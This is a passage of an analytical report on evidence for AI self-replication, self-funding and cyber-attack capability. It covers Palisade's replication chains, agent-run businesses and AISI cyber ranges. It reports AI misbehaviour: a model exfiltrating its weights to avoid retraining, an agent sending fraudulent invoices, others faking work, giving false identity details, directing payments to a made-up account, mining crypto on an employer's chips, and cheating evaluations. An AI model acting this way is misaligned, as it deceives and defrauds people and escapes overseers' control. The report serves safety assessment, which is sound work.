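Almost all of the improvement came in the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. GPT-5 logged in to the target in 45 of 47 runs and never produced a working copy. Claude Opus 4.6 was no better at getting in but far better at moving the weights and starting the model. These results agree with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that models were weak at copying themselves onto machines, and they suggest that the weakness is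 disappearing quickly. The targets were too easy to measure attack skill, so the rise from 6% to 81% is not evidence that it improved.

The results are harder to reconcile with those of Pan's team. A model from 2024 copied itself in 70% of their trials, yet GPT-5, a far more capable model, never completed a copy on a machine it had already entered. The two teams tested different models, but the start-up scripts that Pan's team included with each system may also explain part of the difference. The difficulty of copying a model evidently depends heavily on how much of the set-up the testers have already done.

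Air and colleagues point out that Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre chip, matched GPT-5.4's success rate of 33%. Their tasks differed somewhat. GPT-5.4 had to install a model with more than four times as many parameters and worked alone, while the Qwen agent handed the copying to a second agent. With so few runs, each true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. Still, a small model that anyone can download repeatedly completed the whole task, copying itself rather than another model.

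The team included the closed models partly to estimate what open-weight models will soon be able to do. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap had stayed the same, open-weight models would have matched Claude Opus 4.6 between June and October 2026.

### Copies that make further copies

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could attack a new machine and replicate again. They used Qwen3.5-122B and gave each copy a target with a different weakness. The success rate was 19% for the first step, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. If every copy had only one attempt, about one start in a thousand would produce three copies in a row. In most of these runs, the researchers' own software started each new agent. When the agents had to do that themselves, 2 of 32 runs produced a working copy.

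The team then rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and started Qwen3.6-27B on one of them. The model broke into the second machine and set up a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. Palisade had prepared all the target machines and arranged for each copy to find the next one. The run shows that the steps can work across ordinary internet connections, but one run is not enough to estimate a success rate.

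Whether such a population would grow depends on how many targets each copy can reach. Suppose a copy can try *n* suitable machines before someone stops it, and succeeds with probability *p* each time. On average it makes *n* × *p* further copies, and the population grows only if

*n* × *p* > 1.

At a success rate of 33%, each copy would need more than three suitable targets to produce one new copy on average. At 6%, it would need about 16. Palisade's researchers gave each copy only one target. Time would probably not be the main limit outside the laboratory. Making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, which is long enough for at least 240 attempts in sequence. The team thinks the main bottleneck is likely to be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the right chips, but did not test this.

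The researchers told the agents to replicate, so the experiment measured ability rather than willingness. As evidence on willingness, Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials. The experimenters had first trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. Special circumstances can therefore give a model a reason to replicate, but there is little sign so far that models have a lasting tendency to do so.

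### Whole networks and cheap devices

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) gave an agent more targets to choose from. They supplied a starting machine, an isolated network of 33 machines with common, known weaknesses planted in them, and an open-weight model that runs on one graphics chip. In 15 seven-day runs without human help, the agent copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chain of copies ran to seven generations.

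In the formula above, *n* was large enough in this network for the population to grow. But each attack began inside the network, where every machine was reachable, and the researchers had made sure that weaknesses existed. The count of 20.4 also includes machines too weak to run the model. Copies on those machines relied on the few machines with graphics chips to do their reasoning, so removing those few would have disabled them. On the other hand, the agent did nothing to hide, because Guan and colleagues had deliberately left out features that would have made it more useful to criminals.

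If smaller models could replicate, they would have many more machines to choose from. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested whether they could at Anthropic, using cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. A 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model, completed the whole process in simplified tests, as did stronger models. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

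The tests gave the system more access than the title of the post suggests. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the researchers removed some security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the experiments did not show self-replication, because the controlling model ran elsewhere. If so, whoever controlled that model could have stopped the spread by switching it off. This objection applies less to the hardware result, which shows that a small model can run without a specialised chip. Checks on the customers of chip-rental companies would not cover televisions that people already own.

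Zhou and Freeman expect replication on such devices to be slow, with the population taking days to double. That would give defenders some time to react, but at one doubling every three days, a single copy would become about a thousand in a month if nobody intervened. These would be copies of a small model, however, which could do much less harm than the large models that need several servers.

### Which access the testers supplied

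The table compares the main tests by the access each involved. "Supplied" means the testers provided the access, "simulated" means the model worked with an imitation of it, and "earned" means the model obtained it by its own actions during the test.

| Test | Weights | Target machine | Hardware to run a copy | Money | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Controlled environment |
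| Pan and colleagues | Supplied | Supplied, with login details | Supplied | Not needed | Local test network |
| Zhang and colleagues | Supplied to open-weight models only | Supplied | Supplied | Not needed | Isolated cloud environment |
| Air and colleagues | Supplied; closed models received Qwen's | Earned, but weak and named in advance | Supplied on the target | Not needed | Supplied |
| Guan and colleagues | Supplied | Earned, on a network with planted weaknesses | Earned on the same network | Not needed | Isolated test network |

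In none of these tests did a model obtain weights that a developer was really trying to protect. The evidence therefore applies mainly to open-weight models, whose weights are already available to download. A hosted model would probably also have to copy far more data. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly a thirtieth of the storage needed for the 1.8-trillion-parameter model in the previous section.

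No model had to earn or spend real money, though that may not matter for an agent that breaks into machines instead of renting them. The only test that covered renting used simplified services and different models from the other experiments, so there is no basis for combining its success rate with their copying rates. An agent that can buy a machine in a simulation may still fail with a real seller.

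### Does the evidence conflict?

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues rate the evidence that AI systems can replicate autonomously as "speculative". They assessed 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to a loss of control. Only two of the studies concerned replication. They counted the one by Pan's team as evidence for autonomous replication and the original RepliBench paper as evidence against it.

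Three of the reviewers scored each study as "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient" on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. One "insufficient" makes a study speculative. Otherwise, mostly "caution" scores make it weak evidence, and mostly "reasonable" scores make it strong evidence. Pan's study and RepliBench each received one "reasonable" and two "caution" scores, which left one weak study on each side. Under the review's rules, an even split makes the property speculative. This label describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication.

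The reviewers stopped collecting studies in August 2025, so they did not assess Palisade's experiment, but it can be scored under their published rules. The experiment measures replication at least as directly as Pan's study did and leaves more of the work to the model, so it should receive at least the same scores. That would make two weak studies in favour and one against, which is a borderline case because the rules require one direction to be "dominant". If the experiment by Guan's team also counts as weak evidence in favour, the balance is three to one and the verdict becomes "weakly plausible". Uuk and colleagues gave strategic deception that rating with four weak studies in favour and one against.

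The reviewers gave Pan's study only a "caution" on whether its results support conclusions about the real world, although Pan's team had handed the agent a target along with the login details. Palisade made its agent break in, so it would be inconsistent to score Palisade's weak, named targets as "insufficient" on the same point. A strict reviewer who did so would treat the experiment as speculative and leave the verdict unchanged.

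The rules allow a rating of "highly plausible" only if no study provides even weak evidence against the claim, so the RepliBench paper permanently prevents that rating, whatever new experiments find. This is a flaw in the method, because the paper tested models from early 2025 or before, and failures by those weaker models are not evidence against later successes. The UK AI Security Institute has since recorded success rates above 60% on tasks from the same benchmark.

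The two original studies may not conflict, since their findings can both be true of the same model. Pan's team found that models could copy themselves to a machine they already had access to. The RepliBench paper found that models fell short on a wider set of tasks, which includes getting the machine and keeping it. Uuk and colleagues call the studies complementary because one tests many separate tasks and the other tests a few integrated ones.

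Calling self-replication "speculative" now understates the evidence for open-weight models on poorly defended machines with suitable hardware. The word is still about right for a hosted model that has to obtain its own protected weights, because nobody has published an end-to-end test of that. Better evidence may be hard to get. Uuk and colleagues note that realistic tests of the most dangerous capabilities may be impossible to conduct responsibly, and no careful researcher would release a self-replicating agent on the open internet to see how far it spreads.

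## Trials of earning money and paying for computing power

An agent that rents its hardware instead of breaking into it needs money and a way to spend it. Models tested by the UK AI Security Institute scored well at obtaining both money and computing power, but only on simulated services. Since early 2025, several companies have let models run real businesses. The companies supplied the starting money, the bank accounts and a legal owner, so their trials test whether a model can make a profit, not whether it could get an account of its own.

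### Shops with human staff

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while Andon Labs employees filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. Anthropic reports that the shop lost money. The agent ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that costs $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send money to an account it had made up.

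Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools, a second agent as chief executive, and more machines in New York and London. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a rule that the agent had to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive agent was less useful, since it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it denied. People still delivered the goods and rescued the agents from bad deals, and Anthropic does not report what the models cost to run. The agent also could not pay for anything itself, so it had to ask a person before every purchase.

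The customers were Anthropic's own staff, who had grown tired of pressing for discounts. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had not tired of it, tested the same system with a starting balance of $1,000. Futurism reports that the system ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses to the public. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which has a budget of $21,000 and human baristas. In its first month or so, the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, partly on setup and partly on things like 3,000 rubber gloves. Six months later it still wasn't profitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it makes fewer than ten sales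 on most days, and that on many days the agent's computing costs match or exceed the café's takings. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the company's shop in San Francisco was also losing money fast in September. However, an escaped model would have little reason to open a café, and these businesses have costs that an online one avoids.

### Businesses that exist only online

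The closest test so far is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026. Three of the best available models each started five online businesses they had devised themselves, such as same-day funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business received $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, card processing, web hosting, a browser and email. The rules forbade unsolicited sales messages. All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models.

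| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Average loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $1.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 | $2.63 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $3.33 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent very little, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model could cover its costs. Claude Fable 5.2's results are more informative. Its five businesses spent about $1,711 and brought in $698. Of the people who clicked on their advertisements, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same spending, revenue would have been about $1,640, slightly less than the costs. That calculation rests on 11 sales in the weeks before Christmas, but it suggests that the model was not very far from breaking even. It is unclear how much people helped, because Faisal writes that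 the rules allowed no human help but also that GPT-6.2 Astra filed 21 requests for it.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) had fewer rules and a worse result. Seven models each received a computer, $300 in a bank account, an invoicing service, an email address and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They earned nothing from customers, spent about $360 and used about $2,800 worth of inference. Almost all of them chose to stay idle most of the time, so a longer trial might not have helped. In Bottleneck Labs' earlier 24-hour trial, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, one model took over a working phone app with 61 users. The trial ended with 66 users, no new revenue and $99.50 less in the business's accounts.

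One of the seven models, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices, so nobody knows how many recipients would have paid. The average invoice was $247 and the average agent used $400 of inference, so two payments would probably have covered the agent's running costs. Earnings from honest trading may therefore understate what a model could take in, at least until recipients complained and the payment company closed the account.

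### Simulated profits

Models do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, restocks and sets prices, while some suppliers try to cheat it and some customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had reached $8,018. GPT-6 Astra's score was about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could make, according to an Andon Labs estimate quoted in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

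The simulation supplies the vending machine, a location and a stream of customers whose purchases depend on the price, the weather and the day of the week. It therefore does not test whether a model can find customers, which the real online businesses failed to do. The benchmark is better evidence that a model can stay organised through thousands of messages, a task the agent in Anthropic's first shop handled very poorly.

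A simulated theft is even further from income. In December 2025, Anthropic reported a study in which AI agents took millions of dollars in simulated funds from copies of blockchain contracts, which are programs that hold and pay out cryptocurrency. A real thief would have to reach each contract before its owners fixed it or another thief emptied it, and then spend the proceeds while investigators traced them. The total measures skill at finding flaws in these programs and can't be counted as money available to pay for servers.

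### Freelance work

An agent without a business could sell its labour. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests this with 240 real projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork, including architectural drawings, animation, audio and data analysis. Human reviewers compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects acceptably. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. Testing of Fable 5 stopped after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22.

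Nobody paid the agents, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of whether the work would have been profitable. The projects were worth just over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. If the projects an agent completes are of average value, and clients pay only for acceptable work, its expected income per attempt is its success rate times $600:

| Model | Expected income per project | Spending limit per project |
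|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $97 | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | $38 | $50 |

An agent that used its whole budget on every project would break even at best. The agents may have spent well below the limit, and they also had free use of a data-centre chip for up to 24 hours per project.

If Fable 5 could tell in advance which projects it would complete, it could spend $150 to earn $600. But models are poor judges of this kind of work. Automated reviewers tried by the Center for AI Safety overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a reviewer could detect this only by opening the 3D model. An agent that can't recognise its own bad work will keep sending it to clients, who on a real marketplace would leave bad reviews.

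Newer models have probably improved on these scores, though they still fall short of a good employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met the institute's standard for its staff.

### Earnings against rent

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, argue that an AI system which pays for its own operation is a near-term possibility. Their condition for paying its own way is that expected revenue *R* over some period at least covers the costs of operation:

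E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries).

The list leaves out advertising and materials, which were enough to sink the 15 online businesses before any of these costs came into play.

Air and colleagues, who tested self-replication at Palisade Research, put the rent for a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour. This small open-weight model copied itself in a third of their trials. The larger Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100 chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. The table subtracts these rents from net earnings per hour, rounded to ten cents. The simulated figures spread a year's profit over all 8,760 hours of the year.

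| Business | Net earnings per hour | After rent for the small model | After rent for the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, real | −$2.60 | −$3.60 to −$4.60 | −$7.60 to −$10.60 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, real | −$1.20 | −$2.20 to −$3.20 | −$6.20 to −$9.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated | +$1.70 | +$0.70 to −$0.30 | −$3.30 to −$6.30 |
| Strong human strategy, simulated | +$7.10 | +$6.10 to +$5.10 | +$2.10 to −$0.90 |

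In the real trial, neither model could have paid any rent. In the simulation, the best model would have earned roughly enough to rent a machine to run a small model. That comparison is generous, because frontier models made the money and the rents are for models that would probably make less. But an agent need not rent around the clock, and several agents can share one machine, though sharing the rent only helps once each agent's business makes money.

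A frontier model would cost far more to run. Air and colleagues note that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware. The 1.8-trillion-parameter model from the threat models would need at least 16 H100s, even compressed to four bits per parameter. At the same price per chip, these would cost $40 to $64 an hour. The total revenue of Fable 5.2's five businesses would have paid for 11 to 17 hours.

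Using a hosted model is cheaper than renting that much hardware, but it still isn't cheap. Each of the seven agents at Bottleneck Labs used about $5.60 of inference an hour, although it was idle for most of that time.

Qu and colleagues accept that costs may exceed revenue in the near term, that small errors accumulate over long tasks, and that agents which modify themselves often get worse. They also cite the 2.5% score on the Remote Labor Index, which models have since improved on sixfold. But they argue that an agent needs only one niche that pays, perhaps only some of the time, rather than general skill at business, and that falling costs will make more niches profitable. They mention an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $1.19 an hour, within the range of the small model's rent, though the earnings figure comes from a post by the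 agent's builder.

The argument about niches is right that an escaped model would need only one profitable trade. But legitimate businesses using the same model are likely to enter any niche that the escaped model finds easily, which would shrink the margins.

### From money to hardware

Even an agent with money needs a bank or payment company to hold it and a seller to accept it. Banks must verify a customer's identity before opening an account, and they also ask who owns a company that applies. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks pose significant challenges for agents, which have no legal identity. Cloud companies ask customers to agree to a contract and can suspend service to those who break it. Because the law does not recognise software as a party to a contract, a person or company has to take responsibility for the agreement.

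In the online trials, the researchers opened the accounts beforehand. The agent in Stockholm set up electricity, internet and wholesale accounts for its café and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. This shows that models can handle the paperwork for a legitimate business, but not that they could do so with no person or business behind them. Some of the difficulties in the December trial came from the models themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date of birth, calling it "a false statement about identity." Gemini 4 Neon twice gave made-up dates, so a bank cannot rely on every model to refuse.

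Anyone who holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it without proving who they are. Qu and colleagues therefore regard cryptocurrency as essential to a self-funding agent, and they note that some sellers of computing power accept it. New payment systems such as x402 and Google's AP2 let software authorise purchases without a person approving each one. These systems make spending easier but don't provide income, and a seller can still ask customers to identify themselves, however they pay.

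Qu and colleagues describe a stage at which an agent earns enough to cover its costs but still runs on one host, which can shut it down however much money it has. To survive, the agent would have to start new copies faster than hosts removed them, and each copy would add to its hosting costs. They suggest that providers look for unusual patterns of automated server purchases and require human verification for sensitive transactions. They doubt that central control could prevent such agents altogether, but expect it to affect how common the agents are.

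### Who supplies the money

The need for money offers less protection when a deployer has already given an agent a budget and a card, because the agent then doesn't need to make a profit. The $1,000 that each business received in the December trial would rent hardware for the small Qwen model for three to six weeks, or for the larger one for five to eight days. Deployers have already connected agents to many financial tools, so the practical barriers for those agents are spending limits, lists of approved sellers and a person who checks the statements. Anthropic kept its shopkeeper agent away from the payment page. That restriction is a stronger barrier than the agent's poor business sense, because later models may be better at business.

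A human partner removes most of the remaining difficulty. Running the small model continuously costs $720 to $1,440 a month, which a committed hobbyist could afford, and the partner has a real name, a bank account and the right to sign a contract. People might help for profit, out of curiosity or because they believe in the project. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which an agent keeps part of its earnings and passes the rest to its developer. The developer can stop the agent by withdrawing the funds if the two share a wallet, but loses that control if the agent has its own. The police can still find the partner, at least while the partner is paying the bills.

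An agent with neither a deployer's budget nor a partner would have to earn everything itself, including the rent for its first hour of computing. No published trial has tested this. The online businesses all lost money even with starting capital and accounts supplied, so the barrier looks fairly firm for honest work at the end of 2026. It could weaken quickly, because a better rate of sales per click would have brought Fable 5.2 close to covering its costs, excluding computing. Crime is harder to assess, since nobody can responsibly let a model commit fraud to see what it earns. An agent can also make money from computing power that someone else is paying for, as one at Alibaba did when it mined cryptocurrency on the company's chips. An agent that can break into suitable machines doesn't need to pay rent, so its skill at attacking networks matters more than its skill at business.

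## Cyber tests: finding flaws and attacking networks

An AI agent needs different access to find a software flaw than to use it. To find a flaw, it needs a copy of the program and enough inference compute to study it, and a deployer can supply both in a sandbox with no network connection. To use the flaw against someone, it also needs a path to a system running the program. In the library example, the model found the faulty date check inside its sandbox but could not send anything to the live server.

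If a model can run a program in a sandbox, it can not only find a flaw but also build a working attack and test it on the sandboxed copy. Anyone who reads the attack and can reach a vulnerable system could then use it.

This does not work for every flaw. Many online services run only on their owners' servers, so a model can't get a copy to study, and only someone who can connect to a network can see mistakes in its configuration. Keeping source code secret protects software less than it used to. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), models had to work out how programs function from the compiled files alone. With four tries at each of 262 files, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 99.2%, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%.

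### What the tests supply

Researchers test these skills in three ways. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, they build a small system with a flaw and hide text that the model can retrieve only by using the flaw. In a test on real software, they give the model a product that people use and ask it to find a flaw or turn one into a working attack. In a cyber range, the model has to move through a simulated network from one machine to the next.

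| Test | What the testers supply | What the model has to do | What a real attack would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | A small system with a planted flaw, and a connection to it | Find the flaw and retrieve the text | A larger system, with people watching it |
| Real software | A copy of the product, often with its source code, and tools for studying it | Find a flaw and build a working attack | A path to someone who uses the product |
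| Cyber range | A starting point inside a vulnerable network | Steal passwords and take over further machines | The first break-in, active defenders and alarms |

In all three, the testers also decide how much computing power the model may use.

### Puzzles and the time-horizon trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) first saw a model complete expert-level cyber tasks in 2025. These tasks typically require more than ten years' experience. By spring 2026, the best models solved most of them. AISI has 95 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview had 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to a small group. GPT-5.4, from March, had scored 52.4%.

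AISI also estimates a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task, in expert working time, that the model completes with a given reliability. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% chance of completing puzzles that take an expert 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown from *H*₀ to

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*).

In November 2025 AISI estimated the horizon's doubling time, *d*, at eight months. By February 2026, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. The horizon grows nearly threefold a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then did much better than even the faster trend predicted.

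Nobody knows by how much, because the puzzles had become too easy. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the puzzles and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, so the hours are approximate. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so a pass is not always evidence of the skill the puzzle was meant to measure.

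### Cyber ranges

A model that solves isolated puzzles may still fail at a long attack, so AISI built two ranges to test this. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords, and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

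| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's first report, 3 of 10 in a later one | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The two versions of Mythos Preview caused some confusion. Epoch AI explains that the earlier version was internal and had cyber skills close to GPT-5.5's, while Anthropic's partners received a later, much stronger version. A developer that tests one version and deploys another can therefore underestimate what it is deploying, even if both have the same name.

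The ranges had no active defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up over earlier ones, but AISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks "where access to a network has been gained", as The Decoder quotes it. The missing defenders matter particularly for a model that fails often. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

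1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A system that succeeds in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Testers can reset a test network after every failure, but on a real network a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next attempt less likely to succeed.

### The models of autumn 2026

AISI had not published any puzzle or range scores for the newest models by late October 2026, though it had said it was building harder ranges with active defences. The most recent results come from developers and the companies they hire.

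On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI adds the condition "with the right tools and access", so the rating describes capability and does not establish what the model can reach in ordinary use.

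The main evidence came from tests on a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code, research tools, web access and a goal. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the released product's protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

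Each of these attacks would need a further condition to be met before it could harm anyone. The browser attack works only if someone opens a file the attacker has prepared. The operating system attack gives an attacker full control of a machine, but only if they can already run programs on it. A model with no network connection cannot meet either condition by itself, but a person who receives its work might.

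The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges at the hardest of the four difficulty levels, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Differences between the tests may explain why this result seems to contradict OpenAI's. The two teams used different targets, and Irregular's sandboxes had no internet connection, while OpenAI allowed web access and up to 64 additional agents working in parallel. In Irregular's browser challenge, Astra exploited a flaw in one component, but the testers had switched off a protective layer that an attacker would normally have to get past. The safest conclusion is that Astra can defeat some strong defences when it has a great deal of time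 and computing power, though neither set of tests shows how often it can do so.

Irregular also measured evasion, the skill of avoiding detection. Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra's average success rate in long attack scenarios was 59%, up from 27%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if the pattern holds for others, the skill that matters most against an attentive defender is improving more slowly than the rest.

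Anthropic gives less detail about its own models, saying that Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it had released. Both companies have since released newer versions, so current models can probably do somewhat more than these results show.

### Computing power as a gate

Withholding computing power limits a model's cyber skills even if it has everything else. For most of its time-horizon estimates, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep scores comparable over the years. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports what happened when it allowed 20 times as many:

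| Tokens allowed per task | Horizon of one recent model | Horizon of the best models |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | About 40 minutes | About 2 hours |
| 50 million | About 4 hours | About 14 hours |

The last figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest puzzle takes an expert about 12 hours. For models released in the past year, progress looks about 60% steeper with a token budget of 50 million than with one of 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra computing power.

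The effect of token budget is even clearer on the ranges. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. At 100 million, GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview completed about 22 of the 32 steps on average, and were still improving. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on both ranges. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and the researchers saw no plateau.

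A logarithmic relationship means that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount. If *s* is the success rate and *N* the number of tokens, then over the range that AISI tested, roughly

*s* = *a* + *b* × log₂ *N*,

where *b* is the gain from one doubling. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds between five and six percentage points. The next five or six points would cost another 50 million tokens, and the five or six after that another 100 million.

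Puzzle runs are still cheap at high token limits. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, amounts a criminal would hardly notice. About 8% of AISI's puzzles were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who kept the lower limit to save a few dollars per run would have missed those successes.

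Attacks on well-protected products take much more agent time. OpenAI's browser test ran up to 64 agents for 41 hours, or at most about 2,600 agent-hours. A spending limit of a few dollars per task would have stopped that project, but it would also stop a lot of legitimate programming work. The limit becomes less effective as models become more efficient. Irregular estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token.

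The developer or deployer of a hosted model can limit this access by counting the tokens an account uses and cutting the account off. It has no control over someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

Extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by trying an attack and seeing whether it works. AISI found that models stopped improving within their usual computing budgets on a set of medical questions, where they had no such feedback. An agent that can only read a program may therefore gain much less from a large budget than one that can also run it. A deployer who wants a model to review code but not build attacks might get some protection by not giving it a running copy of the program, although the review would probably be worse too.

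### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker with no password run code on a server. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. Google's Wiz team found the flaws independently some weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

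Finding the PHP flaws did not require access to anyone's server, because PHP's source code is public. The models needed only that code and computing power. It is less clear whether the work required restricted models. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that OpenAI's programme gave open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that it otherwise restricts. But Calif said that it had used only generally available models and no special tools. If Calif is right, restricting the strongest models would not have kept others from making the same discovery.

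Calif also thought its researchers' knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model. That may have been true of GPT-5.6 Sol in August, but the later tests of Astra, in which OpenAI's experts were not allowed to give any guidance, suggest that such guidance is becoming less necessary.

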